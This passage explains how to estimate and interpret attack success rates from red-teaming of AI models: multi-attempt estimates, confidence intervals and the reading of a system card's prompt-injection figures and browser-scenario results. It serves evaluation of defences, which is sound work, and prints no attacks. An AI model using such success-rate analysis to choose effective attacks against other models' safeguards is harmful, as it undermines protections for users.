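where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For an attack that worked in 2 of 25 runs, the estimate for ten attempts is 65%. The tester then averages these estimates over all targets. The confidence interval should be based on the number of targets, because extra runs of the same attack say nothing about new ones.

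#### Reading a developer's figures

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15 attempts, on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. If attempts were independent and every attack were equally likely to succeed, the 0.2% rate would rise to about 3% after 15 attempts, or between 2.2% and 3.7% allowing for rounding. The reported 2.0% is slightly below that range, which suggests that the successes were somewhat concentrated in particular attacks.

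The meaning of the 2.0% depends on what counts as an attempt. If it means running the same attack again, then about 23 of the 1,130 attacks worked at least once in 15 runs. An attacker who could choose the best attack for each scenario would then succeed in 4% of the 28 scenarios if all 23 attacks belong to one scenario, and in 82% if each belongs to a different one. Results for each scenario would show the actual rate.

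The 0.2% and Claude Opus 4.5's 2.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show that the newer model is twelve times as secure. A fair comparison needs the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards for both models.

The system card also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3% for new scenarios of the same kind, attacked in the same way. If they were built from, say, 20 website designs that largely determine the outcome, the bound would be closer to 14%. Neither figure applies to an attacker with more attempts or better methods than the one in the test.
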